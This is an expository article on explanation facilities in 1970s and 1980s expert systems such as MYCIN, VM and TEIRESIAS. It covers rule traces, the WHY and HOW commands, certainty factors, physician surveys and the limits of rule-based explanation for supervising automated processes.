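# Explanation facilities in expert systems and their limits for supervising automation

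## Expert systems and two kinds of user

An expert system is a computer program built to match a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. Programmers wrote many of them in the 1970s and 1980s, for work as different as choosing antibiotics, identifying chemical compounds and configuring VAX computers. These programs often included a component that answered questions about how they had reached a conclusion. Whether such explanations allow a person to supervise the system depends a good deal on what the person is there to do.

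### Rules, and the program that applies them

Expert systems are a type of knowledge-based system, which draws conclusions from explicitly stored facts and rules. A conventional program for diagnosing a boiler would scatter the engineer's know-how through its procedures, where a programmer could find it with some effort but the engineer probably couldn't. A knowledge-based system keeps that know-how in a *knowledge base*, as statements a person can read. A separate component, the *inference engine*, applies those statements to the case at hand. Cardoso points out in *Intelligent Monitoring and Control*, a set of introductory lectures, that replacing the knowledge base with one for another field creates a different expert system that runs on the same engine.

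Most expert systems store their knowledge as production rules, which have the form "IF these conditions hold, THEN conclude this". One of Cardoso's examples concerns a sensor and some water. Suppose a further rule picks up where that one ends:

- *Overheating rule:* IF sensor A reads above 50, THEN the water is too hot.
- *Thermostat rule:* IF the water is too hot AND the heater is on, THEN the thermostat has failed.

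An engineer would also want to know how long the heater had been on, but two conditions are enough to show the mechanism. The inference engine can work through these rules in either direction.

*Backward chaining* works from a goal back to the facts it needs. If a user wants to know whether the thermostat has failed, the engine searches for a rule with that conclusion, finds the thermostat rule, and treats its two conditions as new goals. The overheating rule can determine whether the water is too hot, so the reading of sensor A becomes a goal too. No rule concludes anything about the reading, so the program asks the user what sensor A reads. The user types 57. The overheating rule applies, so the program asks whether the heater is on, and if the user types "yes" it concludes that the thermostat has failed. If the user had typed 45, the program would have had no reason to ask about the heater.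 Many expert systems have a characteristic question-and-answer dialogue because they ask only for what the current goal requires.

*Forward chaining* starts with new facts and derives whatever conclusions they support. When sensor A reports a reading of 57, the engine compares it with the conditions of the rules. The overheating rule applies, so the engine adds "the water is too hot" to the stored facts and checks the rules again. If a sensor on the switch has already reported that the heater is on, the thermostat rule now applies too, and the engine reaches the diagnosis without anyone having asked for it. If the program holds no fact about the heater, the engine stops after concluding that the water is too hot.

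Forward and backward chaining can reach the same conclusion from the same rules. They differ in what starts the reasoning, and often in whether a person has to supply the facts. Cardoso's rule of thumb is that monitoring suits forward chaining because it starts from data, while diagnosis suits backward chaining because it starts from a suspected cause. But one program may need both. It can chain forward from a plant's readings to a few candidate states, then backward from each candidate to the extra data that would confirm it or rule it out, then forward again to choose a control action. The direction of chaining is therefore at best weak evidence of how a person uses the system.

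### Where the explanation facility sits

An *explanation facility* is the component of a knowledge-based system that answers a user's questions about its reasoning. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues show it alongside the rules, the interpreter (or inference engine) that applies them, and a database. The database holds general facts about the field, the facts a user has entered about the current case, and the deductions the system has made so far. The explanation facility bases its answers on what the inference engine uses and produces as it works on the case.

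To do so, the system also needs a history of the session, called the *rule trace*, which records the rules it tried and applied in a case, and in what order. In the boiler example, the trace would show that the overheating rule applied because of a reading of 57 and that the thermostat rule applied next. If a user asks how the program reached its diagnosis, it can then give both rules in English, with the facts that satisfied them. The explicit knowledge base makes this much easier. Scott and colleagues note that where a rule already shows why the system took an action, the system can explain the action by simply printing the rule or a translation of it.

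They also give the facility's broad purpose, which is to open as much of the system's knowledge as possible to the user. They wanted this because they expected experts, and non-experts looking for advice, to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions. Fagan, Shortliffe and Buchanan (1980), in *Computer-Based Medical Decision Making*, report the same conviction behind MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised physicians on drugs for severe infections. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes expert systems in general as programs that provide "expert-level consultative advice", and Gilbert's (1989) review of the field's attempts at explanation, *Explanation and dialogue*, covers "advisory" systems. The designers had in mind a user who is deciding whether to take advice, which leaves open whether the same facility could serve someone with a different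 job.

### Consultation and supervision

In *consultation*, a person brings a case to the system, answers questions and receives advice to accept or reject. For example, a physician might ask a program which antibiotic to prescribe.

In *supervision*, a person watches a system act on a changing process and steps in when needed. For example, *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, 2002) describes NASA tests in which controllers watched software regulate the oxygen and carbon dioxide in a crew's living quarters.

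The Ventilator Manager (VM) is a hybrid that falls between these. Lawrence Fagan developed it from MYCIN for an intensive care unit in San Francisco, where a monitoring system already produced more data than physicians in training could comfortably absorb. VM interpreted measurements from patients who needed a machine to help them breathe after surgery. Because it kept MYCIN's basic method of production rules, many of the differences between the two programs come from the setting. They illustrate four ways in which supervision differs from consultation.

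The physician starts a consultation and gives up some time to do it. The program then largely leads, because backward chaining generates the questions. Each time the program asks a question, the physician can ask one in return. Scott and colleagues observe that in a consultation without such exchanges, the user cannot ask anything until the program has printed its conclusions, unless the designers provide a way to interrupt it.

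In the intensive care unit, measurements drive the program, and an unusual reading may prompt an exchange between clinician and program. Fagan and colleagues expected clinicians to consult VM mainly to get a patient's status or look into an unexpected event. They wanted these exchanges to be terse, so VM was meant to run with as little help from staff as possible. *Extensions to the Rule-Based Formalism for a Monitoring Task*, by Fagan, Kunz and colleagues, shows how VM handled missing facts. In one sample run, it printed a suggestion to consider moving the patient from the ventilator to a T-piece, a simple oxygen connection, if three further conditions held, including that the patient was awake and triggering the ventilator. VM left the clinician to check these conditions, whereas MYCIN would have prompted the user for the missing information.

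A consultation program can treat the case as fixed at one point in time, and MYCIN generally did. Earlier events can still matter, but the program represents them as facts about the present. For example, MYCIN's rules handled meningitis in patients who had already received some antibiotic separately from untreated meningitis, even where the laboratory findings might be identical.

VM received new measurements every two to ten minutes and went through its rules again each time, so its designers had to add several mechanisms. The program tested whether stored values were still reliable and treated those that failed as unknown. It recorded the intervals over which its conclusions had held, so that a rule could refer to a patient "hyperventilating for the past 30 minutes". It also adjusted what counted as "acceptable" to the patient's situation. When staff took someone off the ventilator, VM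 raised the upper limit for carbon dioxide in the breath, but the rules that mentioned an acceptable level stayed the same.

The boiler example shows how a changing case complicates the reasoning itself. Suppose the next reading from sensor A is 48. The water is no longer too hot, but cooling would not have repaired a broken thermostat. Should the program withdraw its diagnosis, keep it, or keep it with a time attached? A one-off consultation can avoid this question by ending before the readings change.

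After consulting an expert system, the physician decides whether to write the prescription, so ignoring the program's advice leaves the treatment unchanged. A supervised control program acts on its own while the controller either lets it continue or intervenes, so if the controller ignores the program, it keeps acting.

VM resembles MYCIN on this point. It monitored patients continuously, but it only printed suggestions, and clinicians changed the ventilator settings. They didn't always follow its suggestions, or follow them promptly. They might have information the program lacked, or apply different criteria, and Fagan, Kunz and colleagues mention trials off the ventilator that staff postponed for fear of disturbing the patient in the next bed. So VM had to infer from the measurements whether anyone had followed its suggestion. When a system acts for itself, some of this work falls to the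 human, who has to find out what the program has done. VM also shows that the four points need not occur together, since it combined continuous monitoring with advice that a person was free to refuse.

In a consultation, a slow answer mostly takes up the physician's time. It can also matter to the patient, because the infection continues during the consultation and physicians must sometimes choose a drug before the laboratory has finished with the cultures. Still, the patient receives no new drug until the physician has decided.

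When a person supervises, both the process and the system keep running while the person waits for an answer. Cardoso describes how, during a fault, conditions can change quickly, alarms multiply, and information reach the control room from many sources. The operators have to separate real faults from false alarms, find the cause and plan a response, and under that load they tend to make corrections inaccurately and in the wrong order. An answer that was correct when the operator asked for it may be out of date when it arrives, because the plant has changed.

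Some supervision is less hurried. Clancey (2019), who had worked on explanation in the MYCIN era and later at NASA, told designers to ask whether a decision is due within seconds or minutes, or whether the work allows days or weeks of interaction with the program. In the NASA tests, the engineers normally checked on the life-support system only three or four times a day. The important comparison is between how fast the process can go wrong and how long a person takes to get an answer, understand it and act on it.

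### What a person may want to know

"Understanding the system" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. Suppose the boiler program controls a valve and lets in cold water when it concludes that the thermostat has failed. Someone watching might then want to know about three different things.

The *monitored process* is the plant, patient, spacecraft or other changing thing that the automated system monitors or controls. Here it is the water and the equipment around it, including how hot the water is, whether it is still heating up, and how near it is to boiling.

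The *system's reasoning* is the path from facts to conclusions. For example, the program applied two rules to the facts that sensor A read 57 and the heater was on, and concluded that the thermostat had failed.

The *system's activities* are what it has done, is doing and will do next. For example, it might have sent a command to open a valve two minutes ago, be waiting for the temperature to drop, and be due to close the valve at a certain reading.

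A person can be well informed about one of these and badly wrong about another. If sensor A is stuck at 57, someone can follow the program's reasoning, with every rule applied correctly, and not know that the water is cold. If the sensor works and they see the temperature fall on a gauge, they know what the process is doing but not whether the program opened the valve or the thermostat started working again, and the two call for different responses. A log of valve commands would answer that, but it wouldn't show why the program sent them or whether the valve moved.

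Researchers who study people at work make related distinctions. Johannesen, Cook and Woods (1994), in *Grounding explanations in evolving, diagnostic situations*, observed anesthesiologists during neurosurgery and compared their cooperation with the way an artificial intelligence system supplies diagnoses and explanations. They distinguished between how colleagues keep one another aware of the state of the monitored process and how they keep one another aware of the problem-solving process. Schreckenghost and colleagues, writing about software that controls equipment directly, want supervisors to stay aware of "control activities and their effects", which covers both the system's activities and the monitored process.

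In a consultation, there is little visible difference between a program's reasoning and its activity. A program like MYCIN reasons, asks questions and prints, so an account of its reasoning covers nearly everything it does. Scott and colleagues include "what the system is currently doing" among the questions an explanation facility should handle, and for such a program the answer is a goal and the rule it is trying. For the boiler program, which controls a valve, the answer also includes what it is doing to the valve.

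## Answering "why" and "how" from a record of rules

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, who was writing the program in the LISP language, added a command named RULE that displayed the code of the rule that had prompted MYCIN's current question. At the group's weekly meetings, people pointed out that a physician might find the same display useful in English, so they wrote a translator. When the first journal article on MYCIN appeared in 1973, RULE displayed only an English translation of the current rule. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* is a history of this work by members of the project, who could no longer recall exactly when they first thought of making the program's reasoning visible.

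At about the same time, Gorry published an essay about work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that set a larger aim for explanation. His group had built a program that advised on sudden kidney failure using decision analysis, which weighs the possible outcomes of each action by their probability and value. The program decided well, but Gorry thought the method suited only small, well-defined choices. He named explanation as one of three problems to solve before a better program could be useful. If experts were to use and improve a program directly, he wrote, it "must be able to explain the reasons for its actions" in terms a physician could understand. It would have to identify the steps and facts behind a deduction so that the expert could correct them. The user should also be able to easily find out what the program knew about a subject. RULE fell well short of this because it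 showed one rule and none of the steps around it.

Explanation became a major part of the project over the next two years. Randall Davis, who was writing a thesis program called TEIRESIAS to work alongside MYCIN, turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW. Shortliffe wrote a component that answered typed questions at the end of a session, and Carlisle Scott extended it with help from William Clancey. The four described the result in a 1977 paper. Tong later reported in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial expert-system shells (inference engines sold without a knowledge base) had adopted this type of explanation.

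### What MYCIN recorded

In *Explanation* (1980), Davis divides the design of an explanation facility into four steps. The programmer first chooses the smallest event the facility will explain, which for MYCIN was one attempt to use a rule. The programmer then makes the inference engine record every such event, chooses a framework in which a user can make sense of the record, and writes a program that interprets the record within that framework.

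MYCIN's framework for explanation was the tree of goals and subgoals that its backward chaining produced. The rule trace is therefore a *history tree* with a node for each goal. Each node holds any question MYCIN asked the user and the rules it tried, with the outcome of each rule and the reason for any failure.

Printing this record in English was feasible because the rules were uniform. MYCIN eventually had about 500 rules, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, but Scott and colleagues report that the rules used a library of only 60 basic functions. Each function has a template with blanks for an object, an attribute and a value. The programmers attached English phrases to these parts, so MYCIN could translate a new rule without anyone writing a description of it. The explanation facility also used the templates to examine the contents of rules, for example to find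 every rule that could conclude that an organism is *Neisseria*.

### A WHY, another WHY and a HOW

In a sample consultation from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN has asked 14 questions about a patient with bacteria in the blood. A laboratory dye test, the gram stain, has come back negative. The organism is rod-shaped, and MYCIN has concluded that it is facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. Question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The part of the history tree around this question looks like this:

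- Goal: the identity of organism 1
  - Rule 009 failed. Rule 003 needs the organism's category.
  - Subgoal: the gram stain of organism 1
    - No rules conclude this, so MYCIN asked the physician (question 11).
  - Subgoal: the category of organism 1
    - Rule 037 needs to know where the patient caught the infection.
    - Subgoal: whether the infection is hospital-acquired
      - No rules conclude this, so MYCIN asks the physician (question 15).

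Instead of answering, the physician can type WHY. The word could mean several things, so MYCIN first prints its interpretation, which is that the physician wants to know why it is important to find out where the infection began. It then looks one level up the tree and prints that this "will aid in determining the category of ORGANISM-1". Next it prints Rule 037, which connects the two goals. It starts with the three conditions that already hold, numbered 1.1 to 1.3: the gram stain is negative, the organism is a rod, and it is facultative. Condition 1.4, which is not yet settled, is that the patient did *not* catch the infection in hospital. If that holds too, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The rule also gives weak evidence (.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which MYCIN prints last because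 it has no bearing on the current goal.

If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up another level and explains that it needs the category "in order to determine the identity of ORGANISM-1". It then prints Rule 003. Under this rule, if the culture came from a sterile source, which MYCIN has already established, and the organism shares certain properties with a member of its category, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.9) that the organism is that member. The physician can repeat WHY until reaching the topmost goal of the consultation.

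HOW goes down the tree. The physician types HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, and learns that Rule 027 gave evidence of .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, gets the reply "You said so" with the number of the question, and there is nothing further down to inspect because the physician supplied this fact.

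HOW also works on goals that are still open. In one of Davis's examples, the user asks how the program is deciding which organisms the treatment should cover, and the response lists Rule 095 as in use, Rule 162 as already used, and Rule 115 as still to be tried. To find the rules still to be tried, TEIRESIAS retrieves those that bear on the goal and haven't yet run, and it can drop any that the known facts already rule out. This is the closest the facility comes to forecasting the program's behavior, and it covers only inferences.

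### The arithmetic behind the numbers

Each number in these displays is a *certainty factor*, which runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When a rule succeeds, MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among its conditions and multiplies it by the rule's own factor, as the University of Texas at Austin's *Rule Certainty Factors* sets out. Suppose the physician answers "no" to question 15 and was sure of every answer so far. Three of Rule 037's conditions then have a certainty of 1, and the fourth, that the organism is facultative, has .8:

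- Lowest certainty among the conditions: min(1, 1, .8, 1) = .8
- Support for Enterobacteriaceae: .8 × .8 = .64

The WHY display showed .8 for this conclusion, which is the strength of the rule when all of its conditions are certain. A physician who took .8 as MYCIN's confidence in the conclusion would overestimate that confidence.

Several rules often bear on the same conclusion. If two of them support it with certainties X and Y, the combined certainty is X + Y(1 − X), so each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to 1. Conflicting evidence was harder to combine. MYCIN at first totalled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Davis gives a version of the aerobicity example in which one rule supports facultative with certainty .8 and another opposes it with .2, for a total of .6.

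But with subtraction, one contrary rule could overwhelm many supporting ones. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes eight or nine rules that together reach .999. A single rule at −.8 would reduce this to .199, just under the .2 needed for a fact to count as true in many of MYCIN's conditions. From about 1977, the program instead divided the sum by 1 − min(|X|, |Y|). The .999 then falls only to about .99, and Davis's .6 becomes .6 / .8 = .75.

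The explanations print only the totals, not these formulas, so a user could see that evidence had accumulated but would need outside knowledge to check the result. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the functions that combined them, a flaw that a faithful report of the program's arithmetic would not have revealed.

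### Skipping the obvious steps

Climbing one rule at a time can be tedious. MYCIN's Rule 140 concludes that a gram-positive rod belongs to the category of gram-positive rods, and few physicians would want to stop there on the way up. Davis therefore wanted a measure of how far apart two goals are conceptually, so that the facility could skip small steps. He defined the information in a rule as −(log CF), where CF is the rule's certainty factor. He doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but with natural logarithms three sample values are:

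| Certainty factor of the rule | Distance, −(log CF) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| .9 | about .11 |
| .2 | about 1.61 |

A step through Rule 140, which has a factor of 1, adds no distance, while a step through a rule with a factor of .2 adds about fifteen times as much as a step through one with a factor of .9. Davis then scaled the distances so that the current question was 10 from the top of the tree. The base of the logarithm therefore makes no practical difference, since changing it multiplies every distance by the same amount and the scaling cancels the change.

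The user picks a step size by adding a number to WHY. In Davis's example, three rules with factors of .9, 1.0 and .9 connect a question about the number of organisms in a culture to deciding which organisms to treat. They make up roughly two-fifths of the distance to the top, so WHY 4 compresses them into one sentence that states only the question and the distant goal. If that is too cryptic, the user can type EXPLAIN to get the same reasoning in full, or EXPLAIN 2 to get it in steps about half as large.

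Davis called the analogy with information theory "very rough". Certainty factors aren't probabilities, and the measure ignores what the user already knows, so two rules with the same factor have the same information content even for someone who has heard of only one of them. The measure also treats rules that are certain as trivial. Rule 162 has a factor of 1.0, but it concludes that treatment should cover a particular group of bacteria in patients with weakened defenses and an infection that entered through the gut. A medical student would probably want to see that step. Davis defended the metric only as a "dial" for relative adjustments, which seems about right.

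### Questions after the consultation

WHY and HOW depend on the current question, so a physician who had just read MYCIN's conclusions needed another way to ask about them. The *general question answerer* started automatically at the end of each consultation, and users could also start it earlier. It accepted typed English questions about the case or about the knowledge base in general.

Shortliffe's program used a deliberately crude method to interpret English. He followed a suggestion from Kenneth Colby, who was then working on the conversational program PARRY at Stanford, to search for keywords and exploit the narrow vocabulary of infectious disease. Shortliffe's program used a dictionary of about 1,400 words to reduce each word to a standard synonym, then compared the result with about 50 patterns to determine the type of question. A routine for that type searched the history tree or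 the rules and filled in an answer template.

MYCIN's explanation component could also explain why the program had not drawn a conclusion. In one example, a user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The component retrieves the rules that could have led to streptococcus, finds only Rule 033, and looks up what happened to it. Rule 033 requires a round organism, and MYCIN had already recorded that this one was a rod, so it never tried the rule.

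MYCIN explained a conclusion by printing the rules that contributed to it, with a running total of the certainty. In one example, the physician had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of .3. Rule 021 raised this to .47, Rule 084 to .55 and Rule 003 to .74. The user would have to work backwards through the combining formula to find that Rule 003 contributed about .42 on its own, since .55 + .42 × (1 − .55) is about .74.

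The program did not keep track of the conversation, so users had to name the organism in every question. To find out whether two organisms were the same, they had to ask for each identity and compare the answers themselves. When the project's members later reviewed poor responses, they found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before.

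### What the explanations were for

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five overlapping purposes of explanation: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Understanding mostly serves the other four. The purposes involve different people, and an explanation that is good for one purpose may not suit another.

Ideally, the person debugging the system was a medical expert, who could spot a bad conclusion without knowing how to program. In Davis's example, MYCIN names *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as possible causes of a patient's infection, and the expert objects to the second. TEIRESIAS prints the rule responsible, which applied partly because the organism's category was unknown. The expert asks HOW that came about and learns that two rules could have supplied the category but failed. After checking why each one failed, the expert decides that MYCIN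 should have been able to work out the category and starts to dictate a new rule.

Davis had planted the fault by deleting a rule, so the example shows how the method works but not how often it would succeed. The expert also had to supply the crucial idea, because a rule trace has no entry for a rule that doesn't exist. Here the trace could only narrow the search to the place where a rule was missing. That was still useful, since an expert reading 500 rules in order might never have found the gap.

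MYCIN's explanations were meant to teach, to gain acceptance and to persuade. Its developers hoped that users who learned something from the program would come back to it, and that people who had seen it reason sensibly about a few test patients would be more willing to trust it on a new one. The program might also sometimes have to convince physicians about the patient at hand, because they are morally and legally responsible for what they do and must understand a recommendation well enough to answer for it.

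None of the five purposes concerns a person who must notice that a running system is about to do something harmful. Tong observes that designers intended most knowledge-based systems to assist people, and almost none to be "autonomous agents".

### What physicians said they wanted

The project's members had guessed that physicians would insist on explanations, and some years later they checked. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing in August 1980, and they made up 90% of the physicians who had registered. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local physicians, a response rate of 41%. (The project's history puts the survey at 200 physicians, but the survey's own count is 146.)

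The questionnaire included 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do. Respondents marked how far they agreed with each one, on a scale that runs from −2 to +2. These are the four highest mean ratings and the three lowest:

| A consultation system should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
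| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | .99 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | .85 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −.80 |

The preference for explanation looks fairly solid within this group. Subgroups of physicians didn't differ in how they rated the demands, and the 29 tutorial attendees who weren't physicians also put explanation first, at 1.78. Half of the tutorial's participants filled in the questionnaire again afterwards, and their demands had risen overall but kept the same order of importance. It is less clear how far the preference extends to other physicians. Nearly everyone in the sample had some tie to a university, and Teach and Shortliffe say they cannot generalize with certainty to the whole country, although they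 later add that they see no reason to expect a markedly different result.

They also conclude that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, even if it were impressively accurate, but the ratings don't fully support this. The statements about accuracy set the standard that a system should never be wrong. A physician could reject that standard as unrealistic and still care more about accuracy than about explanations. The physicians also didn't have to choose between an accurate system without explanations and a less accurate one with them.

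Teach and Shortliffe's survey measured what physicians wanted, not whether explanations helped them. It didn't compare how physicians treated cases with and without explanations. The survey's statement about explanation also didn't specify a kind, so a physician who strongly agreed with it might still have been disappointed by Rule 037. Experiments were needed to find out whether people ask for explanations once they are available.

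### The case for the trace

The best argument for explaining a program from its rule trace is that the trace comes from the computation that produced the answer. Suppose Shortliffe had instead asked a physician to write a paragraph on each diagnosis, for MYCIN to print when a user typed WHY. The paragraphs would probably have read better than the rules, but MYCIN would have printed the same paragraph however it had reached the diagnosis, even through a faulty rule. When WHY prints Rule 037, it translates the code that the inference engine is about to run, so any error in the rule also appears in the explanation, where an expert has a chance of noticing it.

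Davis made accuracy his first design criterion for this reason, ahead of comprehensibility and ease of use. He admits he was tempted to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behavior was unimpressive or hard to justify to a layman, but says he resisted because the facility had to work as a debugging tool. This occasionally made the explanations harder for users to follow. The first eight or nine questions of a consultation came from a special start-up procedure but looked like all the others, and a user who asked WHY about them could uncover some perplexing operations.

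The argument is strongest for rules that MYCIN had already tried and facts it had already used. It is weaker for answers about the future, which came from separate code that simulated what the inference engine would do. MYCIN also asked a set of standard questions about every new culture without any rule calling for them. If a physician responded with WHY, TEIRESIAS reported that the question was standard and counted the rules that might later use the answer, to classify it as "very important", "significant" or "relevant" to each goal. That is a reasonable account of why a designer would include the question, but MYCIN did not count those rules when it decided to ask.

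The trace is accurate only about the program. Like the boiler's stuck sensor, a mix-up of samples in the laboratory would not show up in the trace.

### The limits that Davis listed

Davis acknowledged that the approach assumes a recap of a program's actions can explain them. He thought this plausible for MYCIN because its rules came from experts and resembled ordinary deduction. He doubted that it would hold for numerical programs, since replaying the arithmetic for an electrical network would explain little of the reasoning and teach little physics. A large program with many cooperating processes might need considerable interpretation before anyone could follow it. A programmer also couldn't add such a facility as an afterthought, because the design of the whole program had to allow for it.

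Even within MYCIN, the facility could explain only the steps carried out by rules. The most serious gap was in the choice of drugs. MYCIN was designed to cover the likely organisms with as few drugs and side effects as possible, but much of this was done in complex LISP code that left no record in the history tree. A physician could trace the diagnosis in detail but learn much less about the prescription they had to sign. Clancey worked on moving this procedure into rules, and Scott and a pharmacist, Sharon Bennett, adapted the dosing code to produce explanations of its calculations.

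The facility also had no description of the inference engine. Davis had built his understanding of the engine into the explanation code, so almost any change to how MYCIN controlled its reasoning meant rewriting that code. Explanations of individual rules could also be cryptic, because some rule writers had ordered conditions so that MYCIN would pursue certain facts first, and nothing recorded which rules they had arranged this way. Davis thought that programmers might one day annotate code with their intentions, but he called the idea speculative.

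Davis was also dissatisfied with how little knowledge of explanation was built into the facility. It always interpreted WHY as "why does this fact matter to the current goal?" Users might reasonably want to know why MYCIN had asked about one thing instead of another, or why it was asking now, but they had no way to find out. People who have solved a hard problem often give an account that differs a good deal from the steps they took, because they understand the problem better by the end. Davis saw that a program could do something similar if its explanations didn't have to follow its execution, but it would need a new, separate basis for generating them. He suspected that pictures would help too, since a drawing of the goal tree made clear what took many lines of text to explain.

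Davis gave the example of Rule 050, which treats a gram-negative, facultative rod caught in hospital as weak evidence for *Pseudomonas*. MYCIN could not explain why this should be true, because it had no representation of the fact that certain bacteria are very common in hospitals. Davis accepted that a user could keep asking why forever and that a program would have to stop somewhere, but he thought it should be able to answer at least once. Clancey later made this kind of missing knowledge the center of his criticism of MYCIN's rules in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*.

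## What a record of rules leaves out

MYCIN could not explain why its rules were sound or why it asked its questions in a particular order, and it could not reword a reply that a physician didn't understand. During the 1980s, researchers worked on all three problems and found that each required the program to store information that a rule trace doesn't contain.

### Three answers about one fuel filter

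Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the field, sorts explanations of a program's reasoning into three kinds. He imagines a car-repair program which has concluded that a clogged fuel filter made the engine die. If someone asks about this conclusion, the program could answer in any of these ways:

| Kind of explanation | Answer about the filter | What the program must store |
|---|---|---|
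| Reasoning trace | The engine spluttered, and a spluttering engine may have a bad filter. | Its rules, and a record of which ones it used |
| Strategic | Of the three subsystems, fuel came first because the symptoms pointed to it. | The plan by which it orders its work |
| Deep, or model-based | Petrol can't get through a clogged filter to the carburettor, so the engine fails. | A causal model of the engine |

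Each answer gives a mechanic something different to object to. With the trace, the mechanic can correct a fact by pointing out that the noise was really a knock. With the strategic answer, they can object that this car usually has electrical trouble, so the program should have started there. With the deep answer, they can look for petrol at the carburettor and reject the diagnosis if they find plenty, even though the program applied its rules correctly. Southwick proposes a similar test, that a good explanation should let users act on a conclusion or refute it. He warns that some explanations only make users feel happy with the conclusion.

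He also gives the distinction in symbols. Suppose a program knows P, P → R and R → S, and concludes S. Its trace consists of those three statements. A strategic explanation covers why the program chose P → R when it did, for example because it takes rules from left to right. A deep explanation of P → R needs new material, such as P → P′ and P′ → R. The program never used P′ to reach S, so P′ can't be in the trace.

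### Why a rule is sound

In April 1975, three months after joining the MYCIN project, Clancey wrote an essay about the system's rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under a certain age (8 in his 1983 account, 7 in his later recollection). In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct.

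Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, supplies the missing steps:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug settles in the child's growing bones, by a process called chelation.
3. The child's permanent teeth discolor.
4. Discolored teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. So the physician should not give the drug.

MYCIN's rule linked the first step directly to the last. The three steps in between were not in the knowledge base, so a user could not reach them no matter how many times they typed WHY.

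MYCIN could leave out the steps that justify its rule about children because they are the same for every child, so there is nothing to check in a particular case. Experts seem to leave such steps out too. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that he doubted they had ever consciously taken the steps. A programmer could therefore interview an expert carefully, write down exactly how the expert decides, and still not obtain the justification.

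Many rules need less explanation than this. Some of MYCIN's rules identify an organism by its properties, some state a fact about the world (male patients are not pregnant), and some follow from a medical definition. Naming the property, fact or definition is a reasonable explanation for these rules. Causal rules like the tetracycline rule are harder to explain because the explanation has no natural place to stop. Someone could go on to ask how chelation works, under what conditions, and with which ions.

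Clancey's solution was to stop at something the listener already knows. Most of MYCIN's reasons for withholding an antibiotic come down to an undesirable change in the body, and people who hear that a drug blackens children's teeth don't usually ask what is wrong with black teeth. This means a good explanation may become more general as it goes on, where one might have expected more and more chemistry. For example, one MYCIN rule takes a white blood cell count below 2.5 as evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria. His expansion first climbs from the measurement to a general idea, then comes back down to the bacteria:

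- The count is below 2.5, so the patient has leukopenia (too few white cells).
- Leukopenia suppresses the immune system, so the patient's defenses are down.
- A patient with weak defenses can catch an infection from organisms that normally live in the body.
- Those organisms include the gram-negative rods, and *E. coli* is one of them.

Clancey wrote a program to explain MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. It restated the conditions of each rule as steps in a standard course of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and weakens the patient's defenses. The reader had to supply the rest, including how the organism travels through the blood from the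 lungs to the brain.

MYCIN never reasoned with this story. Clancey considered rewriting the rules so that it would, but he found that physicians often work out how an organism entered the body after they have the diagnosis, and that many of the steps can't be confirmed directly. So the restated rules are true of the disease and help a student understand why a rule makes sense, but they don't describe what MYCIN did.

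Knowing the justification for a rule helps a physician see when to break it. If an infection may kill a child and tetracycline would cure it, a physician who knows that the rule against the drug is meant to prevent stained teeth may decide to accept the stains. Clancey also mentions an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally had to visit the San Joaquin Valley to be exposed to the organism, but freak winds had carried it to the Bay Area. A rule based on where the patient has been would miss these cases, but a physician who knows why location matters could work out what had happened.

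In his 1993 notes, Clancey is less confident that a justification is an objective fact a programmer can look up and store. People can rationalize a rule, or argue against it, in many ways as circumstances change. He had come to prefer a *design rationale*, which records what went wrong when people used the previous version. For the tetracycline rule, that might include any children who needed the drug and didn't get it. I think this is an improvement for whoever maintains the rules, but I'm less sure it's what a physician treating a sick child wants to read.

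### Recording the reasons as the program is written

Recovering the reasons for MYCIN's rules afterwards took Clancey's group many hours with the people who had written them. William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to record the reasons while the program was being written. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which adjusted doses of the heart drug digitalis. Too much digitalis is poisonous and the safe range is narrow, so the program lowered the dose for patients who were likely to be unusually sensitive to it.

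In spring 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say their questions aloud, and he answered them himself. He reports in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) that some asked how the program calculated a figure. Others wanted a justification, such as why it was recommending a temporary reduction, but the program could only explain its methods, not justify them. Some were confused by terms and asked, for example, whether kidney function could be "stable" if it was stably abnormal.

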